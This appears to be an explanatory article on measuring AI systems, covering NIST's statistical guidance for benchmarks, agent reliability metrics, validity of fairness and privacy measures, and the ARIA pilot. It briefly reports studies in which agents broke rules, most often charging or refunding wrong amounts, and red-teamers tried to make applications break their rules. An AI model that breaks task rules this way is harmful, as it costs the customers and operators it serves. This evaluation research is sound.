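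The model that always gets 25 questions right and 25 wrong breaks the second assumption. Its questions fall into two clumps with nothing between them, and the log-odds of a guaranteed success are infinite. A standard fitting procedure would keep raising σ without settling on a value. Questions written from one template or about one passage are not independent draws, so the analyst has to add a term for the group. The last assumption fails if, say, one language model is unusually good at chemistry. NIST claims only that GLMMs perform well "when well specified" and says analysts have some ways to check the assumptions.

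In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) replaced the bell curve with a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can bunch near 0 and 1. They tested it on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems, with five attempts at each. For all 20 language models and all three metrics, the 95 percent interval contained the value they got from 80 attempts. But the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, so the better statistical model didn't make up for having only 30 problems.

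### Results for 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tried the GLMM on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

The GLMM and the simpler methods produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but on GPQA-Diamond the GLMM had the narrowest intervals and the simple average had the widest. Narrow intervals are an advantage only if they are also right. In simulated data, where the true accuracy is known, the GLMM estimated it correctly. NIST also notes that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A model can therefore rank higher on a leaderboard because it is more accurate on the benchmark's own questions, without being better at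 that kind of question in general.

Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because different questions are hard for people and for models, or because the labels may have been poor.

The most useful result may be the split between B and W. A set of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about small tables of data, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question (lower W) but differed more from question to question (higher B). The fallacy task showed the reverse. For a single model this trade-off is unavoidable, because B and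 W add up to a total fixed by its average score (0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14). A developer could look for what the difficult penguin questions have in common, but errors that come and go on the same question, as on the fallacy task, are harder to plan for.

According to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, an online summary of AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues recommend the GLMM mainly for smaller benchmarks, evaluations of many language models, and evaluators who want to know about difficulty or sources of variation. The retail company has one model and thousands of résumés, so it could use simpler methods.

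### The reliability of agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases, so its failures can include issuing a wrong refund or deleting a file. In a March 2026 comment on AI 800-2, the draft guidance on benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University argue that accuracy scores don't show how an agent fails.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 percent of attempts. The first always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100, so a company can give the remaining ten to its staff. The second fails one attempt in ten on every task, and nobody can tell in advance which attempt will fail. Its chance of completing a given task ten times in a row is 35 percent.

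The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper looks at how engineers treat reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars and industrial control, and divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
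| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Rate of rule violations and their severity |

To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times, find the proportion of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three of five attempts.

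This differs slightly from the ISO sense of reliability that NIST adopted, because an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent but doesn't perform as required. The metric also overstates consistency when there are few attempts. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 over five attempts, not 0.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with 20 percent probability, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. Another language model checked the records for broken rules.

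Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. It excludes safety because averaging could obscure rare disasters. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone reworded a request. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

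The evidence for this is fairly limited. Only 26 of the τ-bench tasks were usable, and by the formula above, an agent that always completed the same 21 of them would have a generalized accuracy of 81 percent, plus or minus about 15 points. The study also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and a different one might change the results. The general trend is more believable than any comparison between two similar models. The comment used 14 models, and the later version of the study reached the same main conclusion after correcting an error in an earlier calculation of outcome consistency.

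The researchers asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside capability throughout AI 800-2. In the draft, the number of attempts per question is mostly a matter of balancing cost against uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, together with tests under changed conditions and a record of the agent's confidence. They also want evaluators to:

- report how results vary between runs of the same task, and the worst outcomes as well as the average
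- release transcripts of what the agent did, since a final score would not reveal a wrong refund along the way
- state whether a person will review the agent's work, because 90 percent accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent working alone.

In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left agent reliability out of scope but referred evaluators to the Princeton study.

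### Errors that do not widen the interval

Confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, answers or runs, so an error that pushes every result in the same direction doesn't widen them. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers found mistakes in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. An agent that did such a task correctly would be marked as failing every time, so more runs would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong score. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, accuracy rose, and agents that had been confident and right no longer looked overconfident.

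A test of the wrong construct has the same effect and is harder to spot, because every answer in the key may be correct. If the retail company compares its model with its recruiters on 10,000 résumés and they agree on 93 percent, it can report an interval of plus or minus half a percentage point. That interval does not account for the recruiters' mistakes. Taylor and Kuyatt assume that a laboratory has made every effort to find the systematic effects that matter and has corrected for them, which the company has not done.

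## Whether the trustworthiness characteristics can be measured

The retail company could correct for its recruiters' mistakes if it had a better measure of who would do the job well. For some of the seven trustworthiness characteristics, there may be no better measure, because people disagree about what it should measure. This suggests an argument against relying on MEASURE:

1. Under MEASURE 2, an organization evaluates its AI system for each trustworthiness characteristic.
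2. A result supports a claim that the system is trustworthy only if the indicator tracks the characteristic in the setting where people use the system.
3. For several characteristics, experts have not agreed on a definition or an indicator.
4. An organization can therefore follow MEASURE without showing that its system is trustworthy.

No critic appears to have made this whole argument against the framework. Researchers who study measurement hold parts of it, and so does NIST.

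### Defining a concept before measuring it

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long dealt with. They are criticizing common practice in machine learning, not the framework. They divide measurement into four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a term.
- The systematized concept is an explicit definition, including what to observe and how to combine the observations.
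- The instruments are the tools for observing, such as instructions for annotators and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the results.

Suppose a team wants to measure how much a language model's output demeans social groups. It chooses the groups, then searches the research literature for typical patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It decides to count these patterns and add up the counts. It hires annotators and writes their instructions only after these steps.

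A software bug that drops one pattern from the total is a fault in the instrument, and an auditor could find it by reading the code. If the team forgot to include slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", the fault is in the definition. Disabled people may be better placed than programmers to notice such an omission, but only if the team has written down its definition.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotypes, relied on crowdworkers who received only general definitions. Each worker had to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, so two careful workers could give opposite answers.

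They also hold that evaluators must recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context, which is the second step of the argument above. They only partly support the third step, because they say that people often disagree about the concepts involved but don't conclude that measurement is impossible. Social scientists have measured ideology and democracy for over fifty years. On this view, a company can measure fairness if it states its definition, and the result supports a claim about that definition only.

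### What NIST's wording requires

The first step of the argument is true of MEASURE 2 as a whole, but NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) words the requirements differently for each characteristic, varying both the verb and what the verb applies to.

| Characteristic | Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable (2.5) | Demonstrated | The system |
| Safe (2.6) | Demonstrated | The system |
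| Secure and resilient (2.7) | Evaluated | Security and resilience |
| Fair (2.11) | Evaluated | Fairness and bias |
| Explainable and interpretable (2.9) | Explained, validated, interpreted | The model and its output |
| Accountable and transparent (2.8) | Examined | Associated risks |
| Privacy-enhanced (2.10) | Examined | Privacy risk |

The retail company could satisfy 2.10 by examining its model's privacy risk and documenting that the risk is serious, but it could not satisfy 2.6 by documenting that its system is dangerous. NIST doesn't explain its choice of verbs, so some of the differences may be unintentional. Even where the verb is strictest, the organization writes its own requirements for validity and chooses its own tolerance for safety risk.

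NIST also accepts a version of the argument's conclusion. It says that addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness", and calls trustworthiness a social concept. How much the evidence for each characteristic is worth remains in dispute.

### Privacy, accountability and fairness

Privacy has some of the most precise metrics. In the Playbook, NIST suggests k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness, which describe how easily someone could learn about a person from a table of data. Suppose the retail company gives a researcher a table of applicants' ages, postal codes and reasons for leaving their last job, with the names removed.

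- The table has k-anonymity of 5 if at least five people share every combination of age and postal code that appears in it. Someone who knows that a neighbor applied can then narrow the search only to five or more records.
- If all five left because of illness, the neighbor's secret is out anyway. Under l-diversity, in its simplest form, each group must contain at least l different reasons.
- Under t-closeness, the mix of reasons in each group can differ from the mix in the whole table by no more than t.

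NIST also suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5 percent.

Experts can calculate these figures and check each other's work, but the figures cover only part of what NIST means by privacy, which includes autonomy and dignity. The résumé model might infer from an employment gap and a switch to part-time work that an applicant had a child. Measuring a table's k-anonymity would not detect this inference. NIST suggests monitoring such inferences but names no metric for them.

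For accountability, NIST suggests keeping statistics on how often people override the system, how many complaints they make, how quickly the organization responds, and how often it makes exceptions to its policies. These statistics are easy to collect, but it's hard to tell what they mean. Suppose the retail company's model rejects 28,000 applicants in a year, 120 of them appeal, and recruiters reverse six of the decisions. The model may nearly always be right, or the rejection email may not mention appeals and the recruiters may approve whatever the model decided. If the company made appeals easier, complaints would probably rise even though accountability had improved.

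The company could do better by defining accountability to mean, for example, that any rejected applicant can get a decision from a named recruiter within ten days, and then measuring how often this happens. Critics could still object that a recruiter who can't change the model isn't accountable for it.

Fairness has several definitions, and they can conflict. The metrics NIST lists include demographic parity, which compares how often the system selects people from each group, and equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified people only. Suppose 1,000 applicants have no employment gap and 500 of them would do the job well, while 1,000 others have a gap and 300 of them would do it well. A perfect model would forward only the 800 good applicants. It would satisfy equal opportunity, but its ratio of forwarding rates would be 0.6, the same ratio that failed the company's test.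 To reach 0.8, the model would have to forward another 100 applicants with gaps who would do the job badly, or reject 125 good applicants without gaps. More testing can't settle which definition the company should use. NIST says that how to handle such tradeoffs depends on the values at stake.

### NIST's replies

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) lists the lack of consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the challenges of managing AI risk. It adds that organizations can oversimplify or game metrics, and that a metric may reflect factors unrelated to the harm.

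NIST also allows qualitative methods under MEASURE, and in the entry for 2.13 it suggests considering descriptive approaches in place of overly complex ones. The retail company might learn more from a written account of how recruiters handled ten appeals than from the total of 120. The writer still has to decide what counts as accountable, but the account can make that judgment easier for others to see and challenge.

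If no method can measure a risk, an organization may document the omission under subcategory 1.1 and should consider other ways to track the risk under subcategory 3.2. NIST suggests user research, ways to correct faulty outputs, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults. It also suggests recording how often these risks occur and how severe they are.

These replies work best if MEASURE is a set of instructions for investigating a system. Winters and Fergusson (2023) read it this way in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. They condense the suggested actions into four recommendations: document tests and metrics, keep them up to date, prioritize improving the characteristics, and use feedback from affected people. A company could usefully start on all four before anyone settles what accountability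 is.

### Whether following the process helps

However, a record of this work can show that an organization followed a process without showing that its system is trustworthy. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, turned the framework into a questionnaire for rating organizations, with 60 statements under nine topics. One statement is that the organization regularly evaluates and documents bias and fairness issues. They avoided statements such as "Our AI systems are fair" because they wanted evaluators to rate actions they could verify. An organization could therefore score well on bias testing while its system remained unfair.

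Dotan and colleagues warn that poor implementation can serve as "a misleading veneer of trustworthy processes". They cite earlier research on large companies, which found that in 2022, 76 percent reported making AI ethics commitments, employing AI ethics staff or promoting AI ethics publicly. Only 9 percent reported documenting their data and models, and 2 percent kept a log of incidents. These figures show why guidance was needed, but they predate NIST's framework and so can't show whether it has helped.

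In section 4 of the framework, NIST said it would later evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". Nearly four years later, neither NIST nor anyone else appears to have published such an evaluation. Dotan and colleagues tried out their questionnaire on a small convenience sample, including members of NIST's own team, and left case studies for later.

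To find out whether the framework makes systems more trustworthy, researchers would need a way to measure trustworthiness, which is also why MEASURE is difficult. They could count something narrower, such as serious incidents, but companies that volunteer to use the framework may have been more careful to begin with, so a lower count might not be due to the framework. The nine benefits that NIST expects users to see, such as better documentation and clearer decisions about deployment, are all about the organization. Researchers could check those more easily, but they would not learn whether the systems had improved.

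### The ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to measure AI systems in context through a research program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report on its pilot, for which five organizations submitted seven applications. NIST tested these on three tasks, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

- In TV Spoilers, the application discusses a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
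- In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits the user's diet. This represents risks from personalization, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip. This represents the risk that a model confidently states something false.

The testing had three levels. In model testing, NIST used prompts written in advance. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the application for their own plans and then filled in a questionnaire. An application could also break the rules by withholding information it was allowed to give.

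Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. Although the tasks were simple, the annotators couldn't tell whether the application had broken a rule in 111 of 741 judgments, or 15 percent. These figures exclude cases where an earlier answer made the question irrelevant.

NIST combined the answers in a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (2025) describes in general form. Scores for individual questions are at the bottom, and each level above summarizes the one below. The result is the Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating greater risk. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications.

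| Score | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall validity and reliability | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the worst of the scores from the three levels. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from eight prepared prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, although it did much better with real users. The average of its three scores is 4.16. Using the worst score makes sense if one bad recipe could make someone with an allergy ill, but less sense if the prompts were unusual.

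The TV application's score also depends on how NIST combined the answers. Field testers gave it the lowest possible risk score for revealing spoilers, but 5 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. The published figures imply that NIST took the median of five question scores, which is 5. Using the average, 3.33, would have lowered the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the rule for combining answers is part of the definition of the concept, so evaluators should choose and justify it before they test.

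NIST matched its questions to the concept of validity only after testing, and says that future evaluations can do this at the design stage. It warns that readers can't meaningfully compare the three applications, because each did a different task. It is still working out how to carry uncertainty through the tree, so the scores have no uncertainty intervals.

The example scores cover only validity and reliability. NIST had planned to cover ten dimensions, including all seven trustworthiness characteristics, according to Fenwick & West's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether this approach can measure accountability or fairness. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification or oversight. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluators who want to use the ARIA approach.

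### Choosing what to measure in real use

The August 2026 draft on the TEVV-Athlon, AI 200-2, leaves more of these choices to the organization. NIST's four-stage method starts with the organization's objectives. The retail company could start with the objective of hiring good workers without shutting out people who have cared for children, and would then have to say what evidence would show that it had succeeded. An assessment uses both events and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts of interest.

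In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) warns compliance staff that completing a process doesn't mean they understand the evaluation. NIST asked for comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, so even these basic terms were still open to revision.

Schwartz and Waters, who both helped write NIST's design for ARIA, propose in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) to collect evidence from use on a larger scale. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) would have a testing sandbox and a metrics hub. In the sandbox, large remote panels would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe what they did. The hub would turn the results into regular indicators of how useful the systems are, how much extra work they cause, and how well they handle varied use.

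Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks show what a model can do in principle, pilots and audits show what happened in one place, and monitoring across many sites over time can show who benefits and who bears the risks. They think decision-makers mostly lack this last kind. In a workplace study they cite, people who used generative AI took on a wider range of tasks and their work became more intense and fragmented, which a benchmark of the model's abilities would not have revealed.

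Schwartz and Waters consider compliance checklists useful for documentation but incomplete without details of how real users behave. FRAME could supply some of those details, but it is still a plan, and its panels would often do substitute tasks, as ARIA's testers did. FRAME's indicators also don't correspond to the seven characteristics. They might help the retail company decide whether a tool saves its recruiters time, but they would not help it define fairness.

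Civil rights law can supply part of that definition. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested several language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial bias. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 organizations signed, uses this test to argue that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure and why. The letter addresses that draft guidance, AI 800-2, rather than the framework. It recommends creating benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment, and having legal staff help set the objectives. It also recommends human review, because NFHA's manual checks found made-up content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

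The coalition asks NIST to include tests for two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that a system gives different outputs for identical inputs from people in different protected groups. The retail company could test for it by changing only the names on résumés from men's to women's. Its original model might well have passed, because it penalized employment gaps rather than names. A test for disparate impact, which compares outcomes between groups, could have caught the effect of that penalty, since most of the applicants with gaps were women.
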